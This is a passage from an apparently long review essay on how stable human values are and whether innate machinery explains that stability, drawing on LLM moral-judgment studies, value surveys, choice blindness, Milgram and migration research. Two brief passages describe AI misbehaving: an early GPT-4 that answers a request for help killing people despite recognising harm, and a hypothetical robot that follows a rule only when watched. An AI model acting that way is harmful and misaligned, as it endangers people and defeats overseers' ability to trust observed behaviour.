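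Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this. The predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth among the ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, and the most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. However, with only ten possible groupings, even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of occurring by coincidence.

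In Zakharin and Bates's twin studies, by contrast, the broad groupings had more support than the separate foundations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because twin studies measure which concerns tend to be strong in the same people, while the directions show which concerns a single model treats as similar.

The studies show that a learner can come to distinguish care from authority without starting with a separate foundation for each. Nativists therefore can't infer innate foundations merely from the fact that adults make the distinction. But the studies don't show whether the foundations are innate in humans, because people's writing will reflect them whether they are innate or come from culture.

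### Where models' judgments differ from people's

If models lacked some innate part of human morality, one might expect a gap in their moral judgments. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but they were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity. The largest gap was in loyalty, which covered cases such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

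For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. If the gap came from a failure to learn what people think, it should be smaller in more capable models. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, so the trend may depend on the models and questions. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on one human sample and a small set of questions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may differ.

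Training is a simpler explanation for why models undervalue loyalty than the one a nativist might suggest, that they have never belonged to a group. American liberals differ from the national average in much the same direction, and nobody thinks they lack innate machinery that conservatives have. Models from the same developer also tended to resemble each other, which suggests that developers' choices in post-training matter. Kirgis raises the possibility that models undervalue loyalty because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for. The study can't show which stage of training produced the gap.

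### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

A person can know that most people condemn theft and still not care, as seems true of most psychopaths. For a language model, being moved by a norm means only that the norm guides what the model does.

Most of the studies above measure knowledge. Strimling and colleagues asked models to predict other people's ratings, and they say this is different from human-like social understanding. Kirgis asked for the models' own verdicts, which is closer to asking what they value, but a model can give a verdict without having to act on it. Pushing a model's activity along a moral direction changed its answers to a questionnaire, but the experiment did not require the model to keep a promise or give anything up. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a related complaint that evaluations of models' morality focus mainly on whether models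 match human judgments.

An example in Fu's thesis shows that a model can have knowledge without acting on it. OpenAI published answers from two versions of GPT-4 to a request for help with killing people. The early version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, recognised that the request was harmful but answered it anyway. The released version refused. Both had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and further training made the difference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a 2026 paper, builds on the similar idea that pretrained models already have rich representations of human concepts, which researchers can draw out rather than teach.

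This means that language models can challenge only some nativist theories. Universal moral grammar is a theory of moral judgment, so a machine that learns to judge as people do is at least relevant to it. But the best-supported candidates for innate machinery are feelings and preferences, and a model's skill at predicting norms is no evidence that children could come to care about norms without innate feelings and preferences. Developers did get the released GPT-4 to act on a norm, but they supplied the reward themselves, based on the preferences of human raters.

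### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a child's experience. The closest attempt so far is *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected about a million utterances from conversations between caretakers and children aged one to six, and gave the morally relevant ones to models with no prior moral knowledge. The models could then predict people's moral judgments of situations that the conversations hadn't covered, such as taking care of a pet.

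This is encouraging for empiricists, since it suggests that everyday family talk contains usable moral information. But the researchers used a dictionary of moral words and adult annotators to pick out the relevant utterances, whereas a child has to work out alone which remarks are about right and wrong. The conversations also came from many families, so no single child heard them all.

A better test would use the unsorted experience of one child at a time, and repeat this for many children, because *Baby Scale* found large differences between models trained on different children's data. The record should include more than words. A father's cold silence after his son grabs some food won't appear in a transcript, and on Prinz's account it may be the most important part of the lesson. Researchers have started to make such records. Dupre describes a network that learned to match words to pictures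 from about a year and a half of video and speech, recorded by a camera on a child's head. But that network could only watch and had no feelings to hurt, so it missed what a child experiences after breaking a rule.

The test would also have to be hard enough to challenge a nativist such as Mikhail, who thinks young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code. Showing that a model can learn that hitting is bad would not be enough. Researchers could borrow the method of the grammar studies and remove from the training data every remark that directly contrasts intended harm with accidental or foreseen harm. They could then test whether the model still distinguishes these kinds of harm in new cases, and give children the same cases. To learn anything about motivation, they would also have to give the model something to gain by breaking a norm and see what it did.

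If a language model learned morality from a child's experience, that would badly weaken the claim that children's experience is too poor to teach them morality, although children might still learn it in a different way from the model. Failure would be harder to interpret. The model might have failed because it lacks innate moral machinery, or because it is a worse learner in general. Small models are also slower than children to learn grammar.

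## How stable are human values?

Anyone who uses innate machinery to explain why human values are stable assumes that they are. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking the same people about their values at different times, in some cases over more than two decades.

Most of this research draws on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts ten kinds of value into four groups. Self-transcendence covers benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition. Openness to change covers independence, excitement and pleasure, while self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Only some of these are moral values in the everyday sense. People tend to call nearly every value important, so researchers usually score how much each one matters to a person relative to their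 other values.

### Ranks and averages

Values can be stable by one measure and not by another. Suppose four women rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 10 at age 25 and again at 45. The last two columns show two possible outcomes.

| | Age 25 | Age 45, everyone rises | Age 45, order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Beth | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Dina | 5 | 7 | 2 |
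| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

If all the women rise by two points, they stay in the same order, so rank-order stability is perfect (a correlation of 1) even though the average has risen a lot. If their order reverses, the correlation is −1 but the average stays at 3.5, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the change.

Ipsative stability is the degree to which one person ranks her own values in the same order at two different times. If Ana put honesty above loyalty and loyalty above wealth at 25, and still does at 45, her ipsative stability is perfect, regardless of how the other three women's values change.

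### How well individuals keep their values

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Over the 12 years, rank-order stability averaged 0.44 across nine values. That is a modest correlation, with people's positions in 2008 accounting for only about a fifth of the differences between them in 2020.

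Much of this apparent change is probably noise, though. The average correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after the first year. If people's values had drifted that much every year, the correlation after 12 years would have been about 0.53^12, or practically zero. So people's answers seem to vary from one occasion to the next around values that change slowly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites shorter studies in which correlations averaged 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Six weeks is too short for much real change, so even perfectly stable values might not produce a correlation far above 0.75. Haidt made a similar point about noise in his criticism of the twin study of moral foundations.

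Ipsative stability, the consistency of each person's own ordering of values, was higher. The typical person's ordering in 2020 correlated at 0.70 with their ordering in 2008. But a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their priorities. Millennials, the youngest generation, averaged 0.48, compared with 0.64 for baby boomers.

Values that matter more to a person tend to last longer. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. Participants chose the most and least important values from sets of five. For power over resources, the overall correlation between the two surveys was 0.57, but it was 0.92 among people around the 80th percentile for how much they cared about it and 0.25 among those around the 20th. Someone who lives for money will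 probably still do so in two years, while someone who cares little about money has no firm view on how it ranks among other things he cares little about.

Most of the 20 values followed this pattern, and concern for animals was the most stable, at 0.75. The two benevolence values, caring and dependability, were exceptions. The correlation for caring was 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile. Lake and colleagues suggest that everyone is under social pressure to be kind and reliable, however much they personally value it. If so, caring may depend more on other people than a value like wealth does. Participants were 54 years old on average, and most of those who answered the first survey had dropped out by the last one, so the values of younger or less settled people may be less stable than these figures suggest.

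### How averages move with age

Many scholars have assumed that values settle in early adulthood and then stay stable. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, using two long German surveys. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, starting when they were about 28. The other used 26 years of answers from 19,566 people in the general population, starting when they were about 21.

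All four groups of values kept changing up to age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. Openness to change followed a curve among the activists and declined overall in the general population. However, the general population survey was not designed around Schwartz's theory. It measured conservation with questions about having a happy partnership and having children, so part of the rise may simply show that people in their thirties want families.

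The Dutch results show change in the same direction. In the study by Leijen and colleagues, Millennials came to care more about benevolence, universalism, independence and security, and less about power and excitement. The changes were gradual. The importance of excitement fell fastest, by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 12 years. The oldest generation hardly changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed 11 years of the same survey with a much larger sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, and found that universalism gained importance throughout adulthood. Because both studies use the same survey, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies using independent data.

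People get more conservative with age, as the saying goes, but they also come to care more about others. A person can keep her place relative to her friends while they all change in the same way, as Ana did in the first case.

In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) surveyed about 2,500 Americans and Britons. They estimated that an 80-year-old scores 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old on a group of concerns that includes loyalty, authority and purity. Concern for equality was lower among older people, and care was about the same at every age. Because the survey had only one round of questions, it can't separate the effects of growing older from those of growing up in a different era. The result for care is also less informative than it looks, because so many people scored near the top of the scale that age had little room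 to make a difference.

### Asking the same moral question twice

A lasting value should lead a person to the same judgment when the same case comes up again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone can save several lives by sacrificing one, including the footbridge case. A week later they presented the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed. People rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it").

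The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from approval to opposition or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small shifts near the middle of the scale. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. People were steadier when most of them found the act clearly wrong. Only 8% reversed their verdict on a surgeon who kills a patient to give his organs to five others, compared with 20% for diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one.

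To test whether people had thought the dilemmas over and changed their minds for good reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked them a third time, another week later. A change of mind based on reasons should last, but people who had changed a verdict once were more likely than others to change it again. People who said reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changed verdicts.

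*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren's (2020) master's thesis, found that answers to questionnaires containing general moral statements, such as "You have an obligation to help those who have helped you," were similar in stability to judgments about the dilemmas. This surprised Rehren. Dilemmas are hard on purpose, so one might expect other moral judgments to be much steadier. On one questionnaire about moral foundations, between 13% and 20% of answers changed sides, depending on the foundation.

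However, the first two rounds of that questionnaire were about two and a half years apart, while people reversed their verdicts on the dilemmas just as often after only a week. General moral beliefs may be steadier than verdicts on dilemmas. Or most reversals may be noise, which would be about as common after a week as after two years. Comparing both kinds of question after the same delay would help settle this.

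For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the cases in every session over up to two weeks. The patients differed in characteristics such as life expectancy, number of dependants and past drinking. Depending on the case, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven considerations favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the considerations were evenly balanced.

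We would expect this if people have stable values but weigh them imprecisely. A kitchen scale accurate to within ten grams will always show a melon as heavier than a plum, but with two similar plums, the one that reads heavier may change from one weighing to the next. Imprecision isn't the whole explanation, though, because some participants also seemed to consider fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, which is a real change in how they judged.

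The wording of a moral question can change a person's answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people differently framed versions of moral questions and concluded that the results strengthened the case against relying on some moral judgments.

### Defending a view one did not choose

More surprising evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. One was that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck there, exposing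 reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenters then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Each person saw two reversed statements, and 69% of people accepted at least one as their own view. Independent raters who read transcripts without knowing the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

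Strong opinions gave some protection, but people still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions in general as strong did no better than others. Strandberg's *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, a later experiment on political attitudes, found that people were more likely to correct a false answer if their original attitude was extreme. How central the attitude was to them did not predict whether they corrected the answer.

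People can be led to a new political opinion and still hold it a week later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), people answered questions about Swedish policy on a tablet, which moved some of their answers to the other side of the scale. They accepted about half of these false answers as their own. When they rated the same policies again a few minutes later, 73% of the answers they had accepted were on the opposite side from their original view. A week later, 41% still were, compared with 12% of the answers that the tablet had not changed. The shift was larger among people who had given reasons for the false answer, which suggests that giving reasons helped persuade them.

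The gap between 41% and 12% exaggerates the effect, because the false answers people accepted were mostly on questions they were unsure about. The tablet altered answers at random, so a fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those people corrected. A week later, people had switched sides on about 26% of these. That is still more than twice the rate for unaltered answers, and the difference came from people spending a few minutes defending answers they had not given.

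These experiments are better evidence about opinions than about values. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can sincerely argue for either side of a question about surveillance without giving up either value. This doesn't explain everything, because people were no better at noticing reversals when Hall and colleagues tested general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. But even these principles mostly involve conflicts between values. Nobody has shown that this method can make a loving father argue that his children's welfare doesn't matter.

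### Obedience

People can also hold a value and act against it. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed them to shock another person for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and received no shocks.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. Obedience depended on eight features of the situation, including how close the volunteer was to the learner, how far away the experimenter was, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to stop. Different people took part in each version, so the results don't directly show the same person behaving differently in different situations. Still, it's unlikely that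 the kinder volunteers all ended up in the low-obedience versions by chance.

The pattern doesn't seem limited to the 1960s. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records a 2025 study by Grzyb and colleagues in which obedience was close to Milgram's levels, regardless of where the study took place or how the researchers justified it. In *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, Petrova (2026) reports another study in which people obeyed women in authority as readily as they obeyed men.

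Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible and become its instruments, but later researchers have doubted this. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, many volunteers tried to help the learner while continuing with the shocks, for instance by reading the correct answer more loudly, so they evidently still cared what happened to him. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes "engaged followership" as the most prominent modern theory. On this theory, people continue because they believe in the scientific purpose and think they are doing something worthwhile. Others find the evidence for this weak and suggest that people mainly dread a confrontation with the experimenter, a fear Milgram himself had noticed.

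Jarrett's title indicates that many volunteers may also have realised that nobody was in real danger, though anyone who had just gone to 450 volts had a motive to say so. To the extent that they did, the experiments reveal little about whether people will violate their values. If the volunteers believed the danger was real, they remained averse to hurting people, but that aversion often did not control what they did. That is a serious weakness if a value is a disposition to act as well as to judge. But Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* points out that in most versions of the experiment, some people obeyed and others refused.

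### Moral change over generations

A society's values can change far more than the typical adult's do. In 1770, slavery was legal throughout the American colonies of Britain, France, Spain and Portugal. In 1888, Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it, and today hardly anyone defends it in public. Changes in law are an imperfect guide to changes in values, because war, revolt and economics also helped to end slavery, and enslaved people had never accepted it. But free people did become far less willing to defend it, in only four or five generations.

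Attitudes to outsiders have changed even faster. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Natural selection can't substantially change a population's moral psychology in 63 years, or even in 118, so whatever is innate in morality must be compatible with both the old and the new attitudes.

Such change can happen because young people with new values replace older ones, or because individuals change their minds. Both probably matter. The shift in American attitudes to gay people that May discusses occurred across age groups, so replacement can't fully explain it. For broader values, the Dutch evidence on generations is mixed. Leijen and colleagues found that younger generations started out valuing pleasure and excitement more, and universalism less, than older ones did. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using the same survey,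 found few differences between generations after adjusting for age and the state of the economy.

Moral change often means applying an old value to more people. Many slaveholders valued liberty and were outraged at any threat to their own. If slaveholders and abolitionists had been surveyed on how much they valued liberty, their answers might have been similar.

### Where human values are robust

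Human values are more stable over time than in other respects. After early adulthood, most people keep roughly the same order of priorities for a decade or more, especially their top priorities. But values keep shifting gradually until at least 40, and a minority of people reorder them drastically.

People are consistent across contexts about clear cases, such as a surgeon who kills someone for their organs. They are much less consistent when values conflict, and an insistent authority can get them to act against what they care about. People who cite ordinary human steadfastness are usually thinking of situations without strong pressure to act differently.

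Stability under further training is harder to assess, because no ethical researcher would try to retrain a person's deepest values. The long surveys are a partial test, since people never stop learning, and most participants' priorities lasted through 12 years of ordinary experience. But most participants presumably stayed in the same country, among similar people. Lake and colleagues cite several studies in which adults' values changed after they emigrated or lived through a major crisis. People's values are therefore stable in everyday life, but probably less so when their surroundings change thoroughly.

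The common picture of human values as fixed is most misleading about how people generalise them. For centuries, people who sincerely valued liberty failed to apply it to those they enslaved, even though their commitment to liberty looked stable.

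## Does innate machinery explain the stability that human values have?

Two kinds of innate machinery could keep a person's values stable: principles that culture can't change, and rewards that keep reinforcing the same values throughout life. Values might also last for reasons that have little to do with innate morality. Other people enforce them, habit and self-image preserve them, and nobody can edit them directly in the brain. All five explanations may be partly true, but they imply different outcomes for someone's values when one support disappears and the others remain.

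### Innate principles

If people are born with moral principles that culture can't rewrite, those principles should survive emigration, religious conversion or a career among criminals. Hauser and colleagues' trolley experiment fits this prediction, since nearly every group they examined judged Denise and Frank differently. But they tested each group only once, so the experiment can't show that anyone keeps a principle after moving to a different group. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned the same people twice, many reversed a verdict within a week.

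Principles that everyone shares also can't explain rank-order stability. If one sister still cares more about tradition than the other after 12 years, the cause must be something that differs between them, such as temperament, friends or habits.

Shared principles could do more to explain ipsative stability. Most people rank kindness above power, and a ranking that nearly everyone holds will make each person's answers look consistent from one decade to the next. But the shared ranking might come from shared needs, as Prinz would say, rather than from innate principles.

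### Enforcement by other people

People can enforce norms on someone who has no internal moral machinery. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that this is one way norms spread. Someone who drifts from local norms gets frowns, gossip and fewer invitations, and starts following the norms again.

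If this explanation is right, people's values should change when the people who enforce them change. Migration comes close to testing this, because migrants keep their genes and upbringing but leave behind most of the people who enforced their values.

Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, used surveys of 11,220 people who were born in one European country and lived in another. The country of residence mattered more to their values than the country of birth. It accounted for 14% of the variation in how much migrants valued conservation (security, conformity and tradition), while the country of birth accounted for 2%. For openness to change, the figures were 12% and 2%. Rudnev had expected the country of birth to matter more, because most researchers assume that values form in youth and then settle.

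Rudnev then compared migrants' values with those of the people around them. If natives of one host country scored a point higher on conservation than natives of another, migrants in the first country scored about 0.91 points higher than migrants in the second, other things being equal. A one-point difference between migrants' countries of birth went with a difference of only 0.30 points.

However, people may have chosen countries that already suited them. A young Pole who finds home too traditional might move to Sweden for that reason, and would then resemble the Swedes without having changed. Rudnev also counted everyone born abroad as a migrant, including people who had arrived as children.

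Length of stay had no significant effect in Rudnev's main analysis, but this does not clearly favour self-selection over adaptation. The analysis tested only whether long-term residents scored higher or lower on each value overall. Migrants who adapt should come to resemble the locals more over time, which would make them more traditional in some countries and less so in others, and these changes could cancel out.

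Studies that follow the same people over time are more convincing. *Acculturation Among Newly Arrived Immigrants in Sweden* reports preliminary findings that immigrants' opinions became modestly more liberal within three years, and that how their opinions changed on each issue was related to what native Swedes thought about it. Other researchers tracked police recruits, students, and Poles who migrated to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting early on, so there was some self-selection. Values then changed most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed most.

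But migrants copy the locals only on some issues. *Change in migrants' political attitudes* (2025) analysed nearly 380,000 observations of people from 104 countries living in 28. Migrants adopted their hosts' attitudes to redistribution and homosexuality, but became more supportive of immigration and European integration than people in either their old or new country. Enforcement can't easily explain attitudes that are stronger than the enforcers' own. The experience of migrating, or coming to see oneself as a migrant, is a better explanation.

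The adaptation is also far from complete. Even for conservation, the two countries together accounted for only 16% of the variation between migrants, and the rest was personal difference and noise. An individualist in Warsaw will probably still be more individualistic than most other Poles after they all move to Madrid.

Enforcement also depends on the enforcers' motives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes points out that laws need police officers who don't take bribes, and those officers need supervisors who don't either. A country can't become like Switzerland just by adopting a good constitution. Byrnes thinks institutions work because almost everyone, perhaps 99% of people, takes pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. The figure is a rough guess, but the argument is good, because enforcement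 would be much harder to sustain if people obeyed only when it benefited them.

### How innate rewards could produce pride

*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, in Emotion Researcher, discusses whether the motive to follow norms is psychologically primitive, as some theorists suspect. Byrnes instead tries to derive the motive from a simpler reward. His theory has several steps, which are easiest to follow through an example with two friends, Nadia and Omar.

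The process starts when Nadia notices Omar. Innate circuits in her brainstem and hypothalamus respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and produce a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". Her brain also learns what tends to precede this signal, so eventually just thinking of Omar sets it off. In the same way, someone who fears spiders feels jumpy when told there is one behind them.

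Next, her brain has to register what Omar feels. The circuits that produce innate rewards can't process a thought such as "Omar has lost his job", but they can detect pleasure and displeasure. Byrnes proposes that the signal turns Nadia's attention away from her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, so any feeling represented in her brain during that time is likely to be one she associates with Omar.

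A person finds it rewarding when someone they regard as a friend seems pleased, and unpleasant when that friend is distressed. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. The effect reverses with someone they regard as an enemy, whose misfortune they enjoy.

Approval Reward comes from the same circuit, which responds especially strongly when Omar looks Nadia in the eye or calls her name. He is usually thinking about her at those moments, so she is most sensitive to his feelings when they are about her. After many such moments, she comes to want Omar to feel good about *her*, as well as to feel good in general.

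The last step leads to pride. Suppose Nadia finds a wallet and hands it in. Nobody saw her find it, but she imagines how Omar would react, and that gives her a fainter version of the reward. Byrnes thinks this happens to people thousands of times a day, often without their noticing.

*Social drives 1* (2025) explains why Byrnes thinks she doesn't learn that imagined approval is worthless, even though no actual approval follows. The brain generalises before it issues the reward as well as afterwards, so imagined approval produces a real reward, which keeps reinforcing what she has learned. The thought of a nearby spider is unpleasant for the same reason. If a spider were unpleasant only while it was in view, people would soon learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes.

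Byrnes thinks ordinary training works differently. If an engineer secretly rewarded a robot whenever she noticed it following a rule, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rule, and would have no reason to follow it in private. Heyes would disagree about humans, because in her account ordinary reward learning is enough to make good behaviour pleasant in itself, at least for a while.

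### What is neuroscience and what is conjecture

Some of this rests on established science. Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species than towards other things, so their brains must have some way of recognising their own kind. The hypothalamus contains innate circuits for drives such as hunger. One group of its neurons is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Byrnes models the distinction between friend and enemy on this arrangement.

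Nobody has identified the social circuit. Byrnes doesn't know where the signal for "another person" is located, and the brief shift of attention is his own hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he is sure that the brain contains innate sensory detectors and learned predictors, but he calls his specific account of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Experiments on rats provide limited support. Rats will choose one arm of a maze over another to help a companion, and will free a trapped rat, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes concedes that neither result requires his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

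Research on human pride fits the theory better, though it doesn't test the biology. In several societies, people say they would be proudest of largely the same acts that others around them say they would admire. In a separate experiment, children and adults watched recordings of themselves singing or solving a puzzle. An audience made them more embarrassed about the singing but didn't affect their pride. So people seem to feel proud of what others value even when nobody is watching, as Byrnes would expect. Still, people might be proud of solving a puzzle just because it was hard.

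### Why Approval Reward lets values change

Byrnes's theory supports premise 2 less than it might seem to. It describes an innate reward that lasts a lifetime, but he says this reward creates no "particular force for desire preservation".

He contrasts people with an imaginary agent that cares only about results. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting that, because losing interest would make it less likely to find the cure. People tend to choose many of the desires they endorse because those desires would impress their friends and idols.

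A man might take pride in being tough when he joins the army at 20, and in being gentle when he is a nurse at 45. In this example, his values changed because he cared about his colleagues' respect the whole time.

Byrnes adds some qualifications. Approval Reward can mildly lock values in, because it affects whom people admire, and the people they admire affect what earns approval. Someone who hopes to impress a particular person next year also has a reason to keep that ambition until then. Other drives may favour keeping one's present desires.

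Approval Reward can also keep people committed to long-term plans. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor has never been one, and won't be for many years. Byrnes thinks she studies chemistry tonight mainly because doing so makes her proud now. That pride will keep her going for years if her family and friends continue to admire doctors, but perhaps not if she joins a social circle that despises them.

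Sympathy Reward should make values more stable, because it responds to pleasure and suffering regardless of what one's friends admire. Nadia will probably always dislike seeing Omar in pain. But according to *Social drives 1*, sympathy can fail when people aren't paying attention, don't see the sufferer as a person, see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe the sufferer is fine. People even have a motive to avoid sympathizing, since looking away relieves their own discomfort. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example. A slaveholder could have had a normal capacity for sympathy but sympathized only with other free people.

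Innate rewards can also undo values. Byrnes thinks people lose a desire fairly quickly once it stops predicting reward, because the brain never stops learning. The same process that pulls someone back after a bad influence could therefore remove a good value that no longer leads to any reward, real or imagined.

This explanation differs from enforcement in whom it predicts people will follow. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds would rather dress and talk like 17-year-olds. If enforcement were the whole explanation, they would copy their parents and teachers, who do most of the rewarding and punishing in their lives.

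### Millidge's alternative

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives innate drives a much smaller role. In an account he calls speculative, he suggests that human values are mainly concepts people learn from language and culture, tied only loosely to innate rewards. Those rewards strongly influence people who are hungry, cold or in danger, but give little guidance in a comfortable life, where people rely on learned ideas about what they should do.

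Children acquire concepts such as fairness and cruelty partly by learning to predict what people say, much as a language model does, because the adults around them constantly discuss what is fair or cruel. They hear "fair" used alongside words such as "good" and "right", which already have pleasant associations, and the pleasant feeling spreads to fairness. Praise for sharing strengthens the connection. Eventually a child can decide what to do by asking what would be fair, even when they expect no reward. The thought of acting fairly can also become rewarding in itself and train further habits.

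If Millidge is right, many influences can change a person's values, because every part of the brain goes on learning and none keeps a protected copy of them. Suppose a woman supports a party because of its school policy, and keeps hearing that policy mentioned together with the party's fishing policy. She may come to like the fishing policy too, although the two have no logical connection. Millidge thinks much propaganda works like this. If so, a person's values would last as long as the language around that person kept its usual associations.

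Byrnes and Millidge also disagree about empathy. Millidge thinks it arises naturally when the brain applies what it has learned about its own feelings to similar situations involving others. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that are somewhat alike, as when someone loves feta but hates tofu. He argues that a brain without a special social reward should therefore soon learn that it feels no pain when another person stubs a toe.

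### What would decide between them

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. In a discussion with Byrnes, Millidge agreed that gaining status is innately rewarding, and explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, not only words. Byrnes thinks people can take pride in almost any norm. They still disagree about how people absorb culture. Millidge thinks they do so largely by learning to predict it, while Byrnes thinks innate drives make them want to absorb it, especially from people they look up to.

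An experiment could test Millidge's account against Byrnes's. Researchers might have some people hear a great deal of talk in favor of a new moral value from speakers they don't respect, and others hear a little from speakers they admire. The amount of talk and its associations should matter most if Millidge is right, whereas Byrnes's account predicts that admiration will. The researchers would have to measure what people gave up for the new value when they believed nobody was watching, because both accounts predict that people will learn to describe it.

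In the Squarefaces experiment that Carruthers cites, telling children which group was good worked, but pairing did not. This supports Millidge's emphasis on language but counts against the idea that simple pairing is enough. The children may have believed the statement partly because they respected the adult who made it.

Migrants could provide another test. Both accounts predict that migrants' values will change, but on Byrnes's account the change should depend on whether they come to admire any locals. Someone who follows the local news every day but has friends only from home should then change less than someone who has local friends but speaks the language poorly. Millidge's account suggests that the first person should change more.

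A more direct test would be to find the circuit, which Byrnes suggests doing by tracing where the brain's innate face detectors send their signals and examining each destination. If researchers could silence the circuit's cells in a rat, and the rat stopped freeing trapped companions while still knowing how to open the trap, his theory would have much stronger support.

For now, Byrnes has the better explanation of why people care about norms at all. Most psychopaths grow up hearing the same moral language as everyone else and know roughly what it means, but are less moved by it, as we would expect if caring required a social reward that is weak in them. Millidge could reply that learned concepts also need some connection to reward, and that psychopaths fail to make it. But then innate differences in reward would still explain much of why psychopaths care less. The dispute matters less for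 stability, because on either account people's particular values have little innate protection.

### Habit and self-image

People also keep values out of habit, which can be a habit of thought as well as action. A man who has spent 30 years asking what his duty is may keep asking after he loses the religion that taught him to.

Self-image also helps keep values stable, because people look to their past conduct to find out what they value. If so, their values should follow what they *believe* they have done and said, even when they are mistaken. This happened in the choice-blindness experiments, where false answers that people took for their own could shift their views for at least a week. Self-image therefore helps preserve people's values only while what they believe about their past is roughly correct.

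Habit and self-image may also explain why migrants keep some of the values of their country of birth. But many migrants still phone their parents every week, so enforcement from home could also preserve those values.

Byrnes would regard much of self-image as another product of Approval Reward. Among people who love books, someone will describe reading as what she really wants to do and television as a weakness, but among people who admire the outdoors, she might describe reading as the weakness and a long walk as her true desire. Approval Reward can't fully explain self-image, though, because people with severe amnesia come to prefer things they can't remember choosing, and so can't describe the choice to anyone.

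### Nobody can edit a brain

Others can change a person's values only through what that person experiences. They can argue, reward, threaten or set an example, and the person can usually notice and resist. To change the values of a million people, they have to reach each of them.

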